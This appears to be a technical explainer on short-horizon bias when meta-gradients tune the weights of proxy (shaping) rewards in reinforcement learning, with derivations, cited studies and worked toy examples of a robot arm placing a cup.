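# Short-horizon bias when meta-gradients tune reward weights

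## How are the weights on a cheap reward tuned against a scarce true reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In many tasks the reward that defines success comes rarely, so designers add a second, more frequent reward to speed up learning. Gradient methods can adjust the second reward's weight, or how much it counts, automatically while the agent trains. However, they usually judge a weight by its effect over the next few training updates, while the run may last for thousands. Short-horizon bias is the resulting preference for weights that look best after a few updates over those that produce the best results by the end of training.

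### A robot, a cup and two rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. Each attempt, called an *episode*, lasts 200 time steps. At each step, the arm's *policy*, a neural network with parameters θ, takes the arm's current state s (joint angles, a camera image) and assigns a probability to every possible action. The *true reward* is 1 at the step when the arm finishes the task and 0 at every other step.

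The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps from the start multiplied by γ^t. The *discount* γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. J(θ) is the expected true return of the policy with parameters θ.

The standard method for raising J(θ) is the *policy gradient*. The agent plays an episode, and for each action it took, the training rule shifts θ to make that action more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. On average, these shifts point along ∇J(θ), the direction in which J rises fastest. Each shift is a policy update with step size α. Most agents also learn a *value function*, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. Comparing the actual return with this prediction makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and the prediction can substitute for rewards that come after the recorded experience ends.

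A robot arm that has never put the cup on the shelf has a return of 0 in every episode, so its estimated gradient is also 0 and it learns nothing. Designers therefore add a *proxy reward* (or shaping reward), such as a small reward at every step on which the hand is near the cup. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the many forms proxy rewards take. Usually, the agent trains on the sum of the two rewards, and the designer judges it on the true reward alone.

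In a classic example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward without ever reaching the goal. A year later, Ng and colleagues showed that adding a proxy reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the proxy for moving from s to s' equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some fixed function Φ of the state. Such a proxy can still make learning faster or slower, and many useful proxies don't have this form.

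### Two nested problems

Let J_proxy(θ) be the expected return in proxy reward, and let w be the weight on it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, set out the choice of w as a problem on two levels:

- Inner level: find the θ that maximises J(θ) + w·J_proxy(θ).
- Outer level: find the w for which that θ has the highest J(θ).

The *inner loop* is the ordinary policy updates on the weighted reward. The *outer loop* adjusts w more slowly to increase only the true reward. The weight can be a single number, a list with one entry per proxy, or a function of state and action. Hu and colleagues use a function, so that a proxy can count fully while the hand is far from the cup and not at all once the hand holds it. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, compare this structure to tuning the settings of an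 ordinary neural network, with the weighted reward in place of the training loss and the true reward in place of the validation loss.

If the inner loop of the two-level problem found the maximum, w = 0 would always be an optimal choice, because the agent would then maximise J directly and no policy can do better. The proxy is useful only because real inner loops stop early, work from noisy estimates and get stuck. In practice, the outer loop should therefore pick the w that gives the highest J(θ_T), where θ_T is the policy after the T updates that make up the whole training run, or *lifetime*. The best w depends on T.

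### From searching for rewards to differentiating them

The idea of optimising the reward is older than the gradient methods. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined an optimal reward as the one that leads an agent learning from it to the highest score on a separate measure they called fitness (the true reward, in the terms used here). They found such rewards by brute force. In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and fell when the penalty was smaller or larger. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

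A year later, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gave a more precise reason for the idea, arguing that the designer's goal and the agent's goal should differ when the agent is limited. One of its experiments is almost exactly the weighting problem. An artificial bird hunts for worms that it can see only when standing on them. Its reward is a weighted sum of the true reward (1 per worm) and a proxy that rewards actions it has not tried recently in its current position. The best weights they found were 0.147 on the true reward and 0.989 on the proxy, which makes w about 6.7.

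| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best weighted reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

With the true reward alone, the bird eats about one worm every 116,000 steps, and with the weighted reward about one every 13. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. A proxy stopped helping once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's. The right w therefore depends on the learner as much as on the task. In *Strong Mitigation*, a 2012 paper from the same line of work, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the reward that evaluates behaviour from the reward that guides it.

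Exhaustive search does not scale, so *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaced it with a gradient that improves the reward during a single lifetime. The paper split the gradient calculation into two factors, the effect of the policy on the true return and the effect of the reward on the policy. Its agent was a planner that used a model of the world to look a few moves ahead at each step and picked the action with the best predicted reward. The agent learned only the reward parameters. When a planner's reward changes, its behaviour changes at the next decision, so the gradient can capture the effect immediately. A learner's behaviour changes through a long series of updates, each starting from where the last one ended, and a gradient that follows only a few of them misses the effect of the rest.

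Two papers extended the approach to learning agents. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, differentiated through the update to tune settings such as the discount. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, did the same for rewards. Instead of a hand-made proxy, they used a second neural network to produce the extra reward, and its parameters play the part of w. They still had to set the overall scale of the extra reward by hand, searching over six values between 0.003 and 0.05 for their Atari games. Hu and colleagues then returned to learning weights for a given proxy.

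None of this restores the guarantee that Ng and colleagues had for fixed proxies. No additive method in Bahrpeyma's review both revises its proxy according to measured return and provably keeps the best policy unchanged. If the outer loop settles on a bad weight, no theorem bounds the harm.

### The one-step meta-gradient

The *meta-gradient* is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to w, taken through the policy updates. The simplest case looks through a single update. Write g_true(θ) for the gradient of the true return, ∇J(θ), and g_proxy(θ) for the gradient of the proxy return. One inner update is then

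θ' = θ + α(g_true(θ) + w·g_proxy(θ)).

How does J(θ') change when w changes? Hold θ fixed, since the update starts from there. The term α·g_true(θ) does not contain w, so it drops out, and what remains is

dθ'/dw = α·g_proxy(θ).

By the chain rule, the effect of w on the true return is the gradient of J at the new parameters times the effect of w on those parameters:

dJ(θ')/dw = α·∇J(θ')·g_proxy(θ).

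The outer loop then moves w by this amount times a step size of its own, β. (Holding θ fixed discards whatever influence w had on earlier updates. Xu and colleagues have a setting that keeps a fading trace of that influence, and they remark that dropping it altogether may often be enough.)

The right-hand side is the dot product of the direction in which the true return rises at θ' and the direction in which the proxy moves the policy at θ. The weight goes up only if the proxy moves the policy in a direction that immediately raises the true return.

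Suppose, for example, that the arm's policy has two parameters. The first sets how readily it reaches for the cup, and the second sets how firmly it grips. Let ∇J(θ') = (2, 1), so increasing either parameter would help, and let α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and the current weight w = 1. The table shows the results for three proxies.

| Proxy pays for | g_proxy(θ) | Dot product | dJ(θ')/dw | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
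| Contact with the cup | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| A fast reach with an open hand | (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Saving motor power | (−1, 0) | −2 + 0 = −2 | −0.2 | 0.90 |

Rewarding contact improves both reach and grip, so its weight rises. The power-saving proxy makes the arm reach less, so its weight falls. Rewarding a fast reach helps reaching but harms gripping, and the two effects cancel exactly, so its weight does not change. A fast reach might bring the hand to the cup so often that gripping became easy to learn fifty updates later. The dot product does not capture this later effect, because both of its factors are gradients at the policy's current parameters.

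When w is a function of state and action, as in the work of Hu and colleagues, the same interpretation applies to the weight at each state-action pair. If the proxy is positive there, the weight rises when a step along the true gradient ∇J(θ') would make the actions that led to that pair more likely, and falls when it would make them less likely.

Strictly, estimating ∇J(θ') requires experience gathered with the new policy. Xu and colleagues update the policy on one stretch of experience and measure the result on the next, a form of cross-validation. Zheng and colleagues avoid collecting a second episode by reusing the first and reweighting each action according to how likely the new policy is to take it compared with the old.

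### Three horizons

Three different lengths are at work here, and "short-sighted" can refer to any of them.

Episode length and discounting are both measured in time steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward for finishing 200 steps from now is weighted by 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and rewards more than a few hundred steps away have very little weight.

The *unroll length* K, which is 1 in the derivation above, is the number of policy updates that the meta-gradient differentiates through. One update may use several whole episodes, so a tuner with K = 1 can fully account for a reward that comes at the end of an episode, but it leaves out any learning after θ'.

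The lifetime T is the length of the whole run, also counted in updates. If the arm practises for 50,000 episodes and updates its policy after every 10, T is 5,000, and a tuner with K = 1 unrolls only one five-thousandth of the run. Stopping the unroll at K when the run lasts T is *truncation*. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) explains that truncation is used because a lifetime can contain thousands of updates, and differentiating through all of them is infeasible. The paper also distinguishes the return of an episode from the return of a lifetime, which adds up true reward across every episode of the run. It describes the objective of the 2018 method as myopic because that objective counts only the episode return.

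Short-horizon bias comes from leaving out how θ continues to change between update K and update T, so moving the outer objective's discount γ closer to 1 does not remove it. A larger γ gives more weight to later rewards, but those rewards are still earned by a policy fixed at θ_K.

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues separates the three. The agent lives on a grid with two boxes that can hold food, and its life is one run of 20,000 steps, not divided into episodes. It updates after every step, so T = 20,000. Its discount is 0.99, so it looks roughly 100 steps ahead. The discount belongs only to the agent and plays no part in the fitness score, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues stressed in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). The fitness score is the total amount of food eaten. In one condition, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward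 functions still rewards the agent for opening boxes during that time, so it is ready to eat as soon as food appears. An agent with the best reward based on eating alone only starts learning to open boxes at that point. The search found the better reward because it scored whole lifetimes. A tuner that started at the first step and looked fewer than 10,000 updates ahead would have given all 54,000 candidates a score of zero.

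## What exactly is lost when the unroll is cut short?

With one update, w affects the policy only directly, through the proxy's gradient. With two or more, w also has an indirect effect, because the first update changes the policy's parameters and the agent then computes every later gradient at a different point. A meta-gradient over many updates sums both effects. Cutting the unroll short drops terms from that sum, changes what multiplies it, or both.

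### Following w through K updates

Number the updates from 0 and write update i as

θ_{i+1} = θ_i + α(g_true(θ_i) + w·g_proxy(θ_i)).

In the one-step derivation θ_i was a constant. Here it depends on w through all the updates before it, so differentiating gives a recursion:

dθ_{i+1}/dw = (I + αH_i)·dθ_i/dw + α·g_proxy(θ_i).

The last term is the proxy's new contribution, as before. The factor dθ_i/dw is the shift in θ that a slightly larger w has already caused by update i. The identity matrix I carries this shift over unchanged. H_i is the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the weighted objective J + w·J_proxy at θ_i. It gives the change in the gradient when θ moves a little, so αH_i accounts for the different update that a shifted policy gets.

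Near a maximum of the weighted objective, the curvature is negative, so I + αH_i shrinks the old shift and two runs with slightly different w move back together. The shift grows where the objective curves upwards and stays the same where the curvature is zero.

Write A_i for I + αH_i and g_i for g_proxy(θ_i). Starting from dθ_0/dw = 0 and applying the recursion K times gives

dθ_K/dw = α·Σ_{i=0}^{K−1} A_{K−1}···A_{i+1}·g_i,

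and the meta-gradient is ∇J(θ_K)·dθ_K/dw. Each push g_i passes through the A matrices of all the updates that come after it. With K = 1 there are none, and the formula reduces to the dot product of the one-step case.

### Shortening the objective and shortening the derivative

"Truncation" can mean shortening either the *objective* or the *derivative*. With a shortened objective, the tuner scores the policy at update K instead of at the end of the run. With a shortened derivative, the tuner still uses the long-run score, but its gradient leaves out how w affected the updates before the last K.

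Take a run of three updates, T = 3. The full meta-gradient is

∇J(θ_3)·α(A_2A_1g_0 + A_2g_1 + g_2).

Shortening the objective to K = 1 leaves ∇J(θ_1)·αg_0. This removes g_1, g_2 and both A matrices, and it evaluates the gradient of the true return at θ_1 instead of θ_3. Shortening the derivative to K = 1 leaves ∇J(θ_3)·αg_2. This removes A_2A_1g_0 and A_2g_1 but still evaluates the gradient of the true return at the final policy, θ_3.

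For example, let θ be a single parameter, the speed of the robot's reach. Let the true return be J(θ) = −½(θ − 10)², so the best speed is 10, and let the proxy return be the speed itself, J_proxy(θ) = θ. Then g_true = 10 − θ, g_proxy = 1 and H = −1 everywhere. With α = 0.5, every A_i equals 0.5. Starting from θ_0 = 0 with w = 2, the speed rises to 6, then 9, then 10.5.

| Meta-gradient | Value at w = 2 | w at which it reaches zero |
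|---|---|---|
| Full, T = 3 | −0.5 × 0.875 = −0.44 | 1.43 |
| Objective shortened to K = 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.00 | 10 |
| Derivative shortened to K = 1 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 1.43 |

At w = 2 the arm ends up slightly too fast, so w should come down. The shortened derivative is too small but has the right sign, and it even vanishes at the right weight. The shortened objective raises w, because after one update the arm is still too slow, and it goes on raising w up to 10. A run with w = 10 throughout ends at speed 17.5 with a true return of −28.1, against −0.8 for a run with no proxy at all. (A tuner that keeps adjusting w during the run could lower it again after the first update.)

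The usual online tuner scores the policy after only K updates and also treats the policy at the start of that window as a constant. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that truncation causes bias both by altering the derivative and, separately, by replacing a sum of returns over the whole lifetime with a sum over the window.

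Truncating the derivative does not require shortening the objective. Zheng and colleagues stopped the derivative after a fixed number of updates but kept the lifetime return as the score, using a learned estimate for the part beyond the recorded experience. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) compared the two cuts directly, outside reinforcement learning, in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. They tuned the starting point, step size and other settings of an image classifier that had to learn new characters from one example each. With inner runs of 50 updates and a derivative through only the last one, accuracy was 97.7%. With inner runs of a single update, which shortens the objective, it was 96.6% after the same number of outer steps. The gap is small, and the single-update runs needed about a quarter of the computation, but the result is consistent with the toy example.

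The two cuts also save different things. Shaban and colleagues compare the memory and time needed to compute the derivative. Standard backpropagation works from the last update to the first and must store every intermediate policy. For a network with a million parameters and T = 5,000, that is five billion numbers. Storing only some of the policies and recomputing the rest reduces this to roughly 70 million but doubles the computing time. Shortening the derivative to K updates reduces it to K million.

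Running the recursion forwards instead requires storing only dθ_i/dw, which is a million numbers for each reward weight. The running time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so this approach suits a designer with three proxies but not one whose w is a neural network. One variant of Hu and colleagues' method accumulates the derivative this way. Xu and colleagues' fading trace is a rougher version that replaces the matrix A_i with a single number between 0 and 1. With only a few weights, then, memory is no reason to shorten the derivative. But a running total covers only past updates. It cannot supply ∇J(θ_T) at update 100, so it does not lengthen a shortened objective.

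### When does the influence of early updates fade?

How much a shortened derivative loses depends on the A matrices. The part of dθ_T/dw that it drops is

A_{T−1}···A_{T−K}·dθ_{T−K}/dw,

or everything that w had done to the policy before the window, passed through the K updates inside it. If every one of those updates shrinks differences between policies by a constant factor, the dropped part shrinks geometrically with K.

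Shaban and colleagues turned this into a bound. Translated to rewards, suppose the weighted objective curves downwards in every direction, everywhere, with curvature at least μ, and that α is small enough for the updates not to overshoot. Then the error in the meta-gradient is at most

(1 − αμ)^K · ‖∇J(θ_T)‖ · G/μ,

where G is the largest length of g_proxy before the window. The product αμ decides everything. If it is 0.1, a window of 22 updates cuts the bound to a tenth of its starting value. If it is 0.001, because the step size is small or the ground is nearly flat, the same reduction takes about 2,300 updates, nearly half of a 5,000-update run.

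It also matters that the objective curves downwards everywhere. If it does so only around the last few policies, differences may have grown during the earlier updates, by up to a factor of 2 each time. The bound then gains an extra factor of 2^(T−K+1). With T = 5,000 and K = 100, this factor has almost 1,500 digits, so the bound is too large to be useful. That is a worst case, but curvature also mattered in practice. In the character-learning experiment, the error fell exponentially with K only when a penalty kept the network's parameters close to fixed centres.

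Shaban and colleagues also have a stronger result. Under further conditions, the outer loop reaches a point where the exact meta-gradient is zero, even with K = 1. This explains why the shortened derivative in the toy example stopped at the right weight. One condition is that the outer objective must not interfere with the derivative by depending directly on w. Reward weights always satisfy this, because J depends on w only through θ. Another condition, which usually fails, is that the tuned quantities must be able to push the inner parameters in every direction. This requires at least as many weights as policy parameters. The toy example has one of each, but a real policy network has far more parameters than any short list of proxies has weights. When the same group tuned 5,000 example weights for a classifier with 7,850 parameters, the outer loop settled at points where the exact gradient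 was not zero.

There is a more basic reason to doubt that geometric decay helps a reward tuner much. If an inner loop shrinks all differences everywhere, its starting point soon stops mattering and it ends near the single best policy for its weighted reward. The best w is then close to 0, as with any inner loop that finds the maximum. A proxy is useful when the agent is stuck or in a flat region, but there the A matrices are close to I or larger, so the effects of early pushes persist instead of decaying.

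### What the DRILL bound covers

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem with a geometric bound in *DRILL*. Their robot policies practise inside a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen next. The outer loop adjusts the world model's parameters, which take the place of w, so that the policy does better in a separate simulator after one practice update.

The theorem assumes that the bias of the truncated meta-gradient is at most Bρ^K, for some constant B and some ρ between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the smallest expected squared gradient reached within R outer steps is at most the sum of three terms. The first falls as 1/R, and the second comes from noise and falls as 1/√R. The third is of order B²ρ^(2K) and does not shrink with more outer steps.

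The theorem therefore assumes the geometric decay rather than proving it. Kang and colleagues measured ρ on two small problems where they could compute the exact meta-gradient, and found 0.64 in a grid world and 0.73 on ten simulated manipulation tasks. They also warn that the guarantee stops being informative as ρ approaches 1. It is loose even at moderate values. With B and ρ both at 0.8 and K = 2, the setting they used, the truncation term is about 0.79, compared with a typical gradient length of 1. The noise term after 10,000 outer steps is about 0.007. Getting the truncation term below the noise term would take K = 13, so they chose K = 2 based on experiments.

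In *DRILL*, K counts the steps of an imagined episode that the derivative passes through (2 out of 50), all inside a single policy update, so the unroll length in the notation used here is always 1. The theorem also fixes the policy from which that update starts, and Kang and colleagues state that it does not prove convergence when policy and world model change together. If ρ^K were exactly 0, the outer loop would have the exact gradient of the return after one update. The bound therefore does not measure the bias from tuning reward weights on that return instead of the return after a thousand updates.

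### The path through the data

The toy example used exact gradients, but a real agent estimates its gradients from episodes it has just played, so w also affects θ_2 by changing those episodes. A larger w changes θ_1, and an agent with the changed policy plays different episodes, which produce a different θ_2. Backpropagating through the recorded updates treats the episodes as fixed, so it omits this effect.

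Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues derived the missing term in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), where they tuned the starting parameters of simulated robots that had to adapt to failing legs or new sumo opponents. They traced the omission to MAML, a widely used 2017 method for learning starting parameters, whose derivation does not average over the data that the inner update uses.

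Vuorio and colleagues restate the result for any tuned quantity. Let D_j be the batch of episodes played with θ_j, let τ_k be an episode played with θ_k, and let R(τ_k) be its true return. If the outer objective J_K is the sum of the expected returns of θ_0 to θ_K, then

dJ_K/dw = Σ_{k=0}^{K} E[ R(τ_k)·( ∇log p(τ_k; θ_k)·dθ_k/dw + Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} ∇log p(D_j; θ_j)·dθ_j/dw ) ].

The first term in the inner brackets is the direct meta-gradient, which measures how w makes a good episode more or less likely by shifting θ_k. The inner sum is the *sampling correction*. For each earlier batch, it measures how much w changed the probability of collecting that batch and weights the change by the return that followed.

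For reward weights, the correction is zero when K = 1, because the only earlier batch is D_0 and the policy that generated it does not depend on w (dθ_0/dw = 0). When K ≥ 2, omitting the correction causes a bias, and Vuorio and colleagues report that most meta-gradient algorithms omit it.

Suppose the arm chooses the right grip with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and earns 1 if it does, so J(θ) = p. At p = 0.1 the true second derivative of J is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0.072, so the return curves upwards and early progress speeds up later progress. Differentiating the sampled update with its episodes fixed gives −p²(1 − p) = −0.009 on average, which has the wrong sign. The missing 0.081 comes from the policy's effect on the data. A slightly better policy collects more successes, and more successes make the next update larger. Playing more episodes per update does not remove this error, because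 −0.009 is already the average.

Some methods, such as DiCE from 2018, instead estimate the Hessian of the expected return and put it into the recursion. This approach is correct for an agent that follows the exact gradient, since its later policies don't depend on chance. Vuorio and colleagues show that this approach is biased for an agent that learns from finite samples.

Grouping the formula by batch shows that each batch, through its probability, gets credit for all the return from that point on. Zheng and colleagues weight each action the same way when they use the lifetime return, so their method includes the path through the data without a separate correction. Its accuracy is limited by their shortened derivative and their estimate of later returns. Shortening the derivative also distorts the separate correction, because each term of the correction contains dθ_j/dw. Adding the correction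 to a truncated meta-gradient can therefore increase the total error, although Vuorio and colleagues still found better final settings with it in some experiments.

### Bias and variance

All of these omissions cause *bias*, meaning the average of the tuner's estimates differs from the true derivative, however many it averages. Averaging does reduce *variance*, the scatter of single estimates around their own average. Restoring the missing terms usually reduces bias but increases variance.

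The sampling correction removes bias but adds a lot of noise. The term log p(D_j; θ_j) is a sum over every episode in the batch, and the formula multiplies its whole gradient by a later return that most of those episodes did little to cause. Larger batches normally make a policy gradient less noisy, but here they add noise, which can be reduced by averaging over more parallel training runs. Subtracting a value function's prediction from the return, the usual way to reduce noise, brings back some bias if the value function learned from the same batches. Vuorio and colleagues therefore multiply the correction by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which lets the designer choose how much bias to accept.

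A shortened derivative allows a similar exchange. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019) cites work by Tallec and Ollivier (2017), who removed the bias of truncated backpropagation by choosing the cut-off at random and scaling up the terms that survive. In the three-update example, dθ_3/dw is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. Suppose we always keep the first term, keep the second with probability ½, and keep the third only when the second is kept, with overall probability ¼. We then divide each kept term by its probability of being kept. The estimate is 0.5 half the time, 1.0 a quarter of the time and 1.5 a quarter of the time. Its average is exactly 0.875, while a fixed cut-off at K = 1 gives 0.5 every time.

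## Why does a short horizon pick the wrong weights?

The terms that a short unroll leaves out do harm mainly when they have the opposite sign from the terms it keeps. This happens often, because a setting that brings quick gains can slow down everything that comes later. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They tuned the inner step size α of ordinary neural networks, not reward weights, and measured success by a loss, where lower is better. They computed their derivatives exactly through the whole unroll, so the errors they found come from the shortened objective alone.

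### Steep directions and shallow ones

Wu and colleagues started with a *noisy quadratic*, a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at θ = 0. Its curvature in direction i is h_i, which is large where the bowl is steep and small where it is shallow. Each update uses the correct curvature, but the minimum is shifted in direction i by a random amount with variance σ_i². This imitates the noise from training on small random batches.

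Let A_i be the expected squared distance from the minimum in direction i. One update changes it to

(1 − αh_i)²·A_i + α²h_i²σ_i²,

and the part of the loss that training can remove is ½Σh_i·A_i. The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is fresh noise. A larger α removes old error faster (up to a point) but adds more noise, and the same α has to serve every direction. Wu and colleagues set σ_i² = 1/h_i in their experiment, so one update adds noise worth ½α²h_i² to the loss. A direction that is 100 times steeper then adds 10,000 times as much noise.

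An example with two directions shows the consequence. The steep direction has curvature 1 and currently contributes 0.05 to the loss, while the shallow one has curvature 0.01 and contributes 5. A *greedy* tuner picks the α that gives the lowest expected loss after the next update. In this example, its α starts at about 0.18 and slowly falls. The table compares this tuner with a constant α = 1.

| Updates | Loss, greedy α | Loss, α = 1 |
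|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 5.03 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The greedy choice keeps noise low in the steep direction, which improves the objective immediately but leaves the shallow direction almost where it was. With α = 1, noise in the steep direction makes the objective 0.5 worse from the first update onwards, but the shallow direction improves more than five times as fast as under the greedy choice. A few updates with a smaller α at the end would remove most of that noise.

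Wu and colleagues ran the comparison with 1,000 directions, tuning both α and momentum (the share of the previous step that carries over into the next). After 250 updates, the loss was 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the loss at that point, 42.19 for the best constant settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. Retuning at every update with a horizon of one therefore did worse than choosing settings once for the whole run. The optimised schedule kept the step size high for about 50 updates before reducing it. During those updates, the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

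*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, a 2024 analysis of language-model training, explains the same trade-off by comparing the loss landscape to a river in a steep valley. Large steps bounce between the hillsides, which raises the loss in the short term, but they move downstream faster.

### The same reversal in neural networks

The quadratic is a toy problem, so Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tuned the step size's starting value and decay rate, scoring each schedule after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates. They then trained for 20,000 updates with the best schedule for each horizon. The schedule tuned for 100 updates produced a final training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one tuned for 20,000. Classification error differed less, but the network trained with the 100-update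 schedule was still badly undertrained.

Adjusting the settings during training did not help. With a lookahead of five updates, the tuner quickly cut the step size to very small values on both MNIST and a set of small colour photographs, whatever its starting value.

The bias also appears in methods that don't use derivatives. *Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) observed in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that this method lowers the learning rate from the start because doing so brings an immediate gain, but ends up performing worse than a good hand-made schedule.

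The clearest recent evidence is an exhaustive search by Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*. They split a language model's training into 16 intervals and let the learning rate stay the same or drop at the end of each. They compared 4,842 such schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the start of the best schedule for a longer one. A tuner that commits to the best result so far therefore cannot reach the best long schedule, however accurate its measurements are.

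Settings tuned for a long run also do badly when the run is short, so a longer horizon is not always better. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained on schedules tuned for long runs had substantially higher loss at earlier checkpoints than models trained on schedules tuned for those shorter lengths.

Using the full horizon does not always make much difference. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, a 2021 study of gradient-based tuning, compared short horizons with differentiation through entire runs of 200 to 1,000 updates. The full horizon gave substantially better final results on small tabular datasets, but the methods finished with similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The study suggests that a more complicated loss may have many local optima of similar quality, and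 that even a tuner with the full horizon gets stuck in one.

### When is greedy tuning harmless?

Wu and colleagues found that the greedy choice is optimal on a quadratic if the problem is either deterministic (the gradients contain no noise) or spherical (the curvature and noise are the same in every direction). When they removed the noise from their 1,000-direction problem, the greedy and optimised schedules matched. They concluded that the bias needs both noise and uneven curvature.

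The reaching-speed example from the previous section satisfies both conditions, because its true return is a noiseless, one-dimensional bowl. A constant w = 10, the best weight for one update, did great damage there over three. But if the tuner can choose the best w afresh before every update, it finds an optimal sequence of weights. It first sets w = 10, which takes the speed from 0 to the ideal 10 in one update, and then w = 0, which keeps it there.

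The first condition is narrower than it sounds. Without noise, the greedy choice is optimal when the tuner can set both step size and momentum freely at each update, but it can fail without momentum. For example, on a noiseless quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 10, a run that starts one unit from the minimum in each direction has a loss of 5.5. Step sizes of 0.1 and then 1 reach the minimum exactly, since each removes the error in one direction. The greedy step sizes, about 0.101 and then 0.918, leave a loss of 0.03.

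Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found a larger effect of this kind when only one setting can vary. They studied *warm-up*, which means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. In their language models, a run with a longer warm-up could start worse than one with a shorter warm-up but finish better, even when both were stable. In the best runs of 128,000 updates, warm-up lasted 30,000 to 50,000 updates.

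This reversal also occurs in a noiseless quadratic with two directions. In a direction so steep that αh = 1.999, an update at the full learning rate overshoots the minimum, lands almost as far away on the other side, and removes only 0.2% of the loss. At half that rate, a single update lands almost exactly on the minimum. Warm-up passes through these lower rates and so removes the loss in the steep direction, but it makes slower progress in the shallow one. A short horizon can therefore mislead even without noise if the setting being tuned forces a trade-off between early and late progress.

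A reward weight is usually such a setting. It shifts effort from some behaviours to others, rather than letting the tuner choose a separate step for every direction. The true return is also rarely bowl-shaped, because skills often raise the return only once the agent has learned several of them.

### A shortcut and a main route

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the robot arm can get the cup onto the shelf in two ways. It can toss the cup, which works occasionally after little practice but never becomes reliable. Or it can grip the cup and set it down carefully, which works only if both steps succeed.

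Let u be the amount of practice at tossing and v the amount at the careful route. The true reward alone directs all practice to tossing, and a proxy that pays for careful handling redirects a share w of it, with w between 0 and 1. Each update therefore adds 1 − w to u and w to v. The probability of success is

J = 0.0025u + 0.0001v².

The square appears because the grip and the placing each succeed with probability 0.01v. The tuner faces no randomness in this example and can calculate every derivative exactly.

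After K updates with a constant weight w, u = K(1 − w) and v = Kw, so the slope of J with respect to w is −0.0025K + 0.0002K²w.

| Updates K | J at w = 0 | J at w = 1 | Slope at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | −0.01 |
| 25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |

After five updates, the arm that ignored the proxy succeeds five times as often as the arm that followed it. After 100, the arm that followed the proxy succeeds every time, and the other succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. A tuner with K = 5 correctly computes the slope of performance after five updates, which is negative at every w between 0 and 1, so it lowers w from any starting point.

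The zero gradient in the middle row (K = 25, w = 0.5) marks the worst weight rather than the best, because J is 0.047 there, lower than at either extreme. The full horizon has a related weakness. At K = 100 the slope is negative for w below 0.125, so a tuner that starts there moves towards 0 even though its horizon covers the whole run. Gradient methods ordinarily fail to cross a dip like this, and a longer horizon would shrink the dip but not remove it.

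A tuner that looks one update ahead and adjusts w during training has a slope of −0.0025 + 0.0002v, where v is the careful practice after the update. The slope is positive, and the tuner raises w, only when v exceeds 12.5. Until then, the tuner keeps lowering w, which prevents the practice that would make the slope positive.

Whether v gets there depends on the outer step size β. Take a run of 100 updates that starts at w = 0.5:

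- With β = 20, w reaches 0 after 13 updates. By then v is about 3.1, where it stays, and the arm finishes with a success rate of 0.24.
- With β = 1, w sinks only to 0.47 before v passes 12.5. It then climbs to 0.75, and the arm finishes at 0.41.

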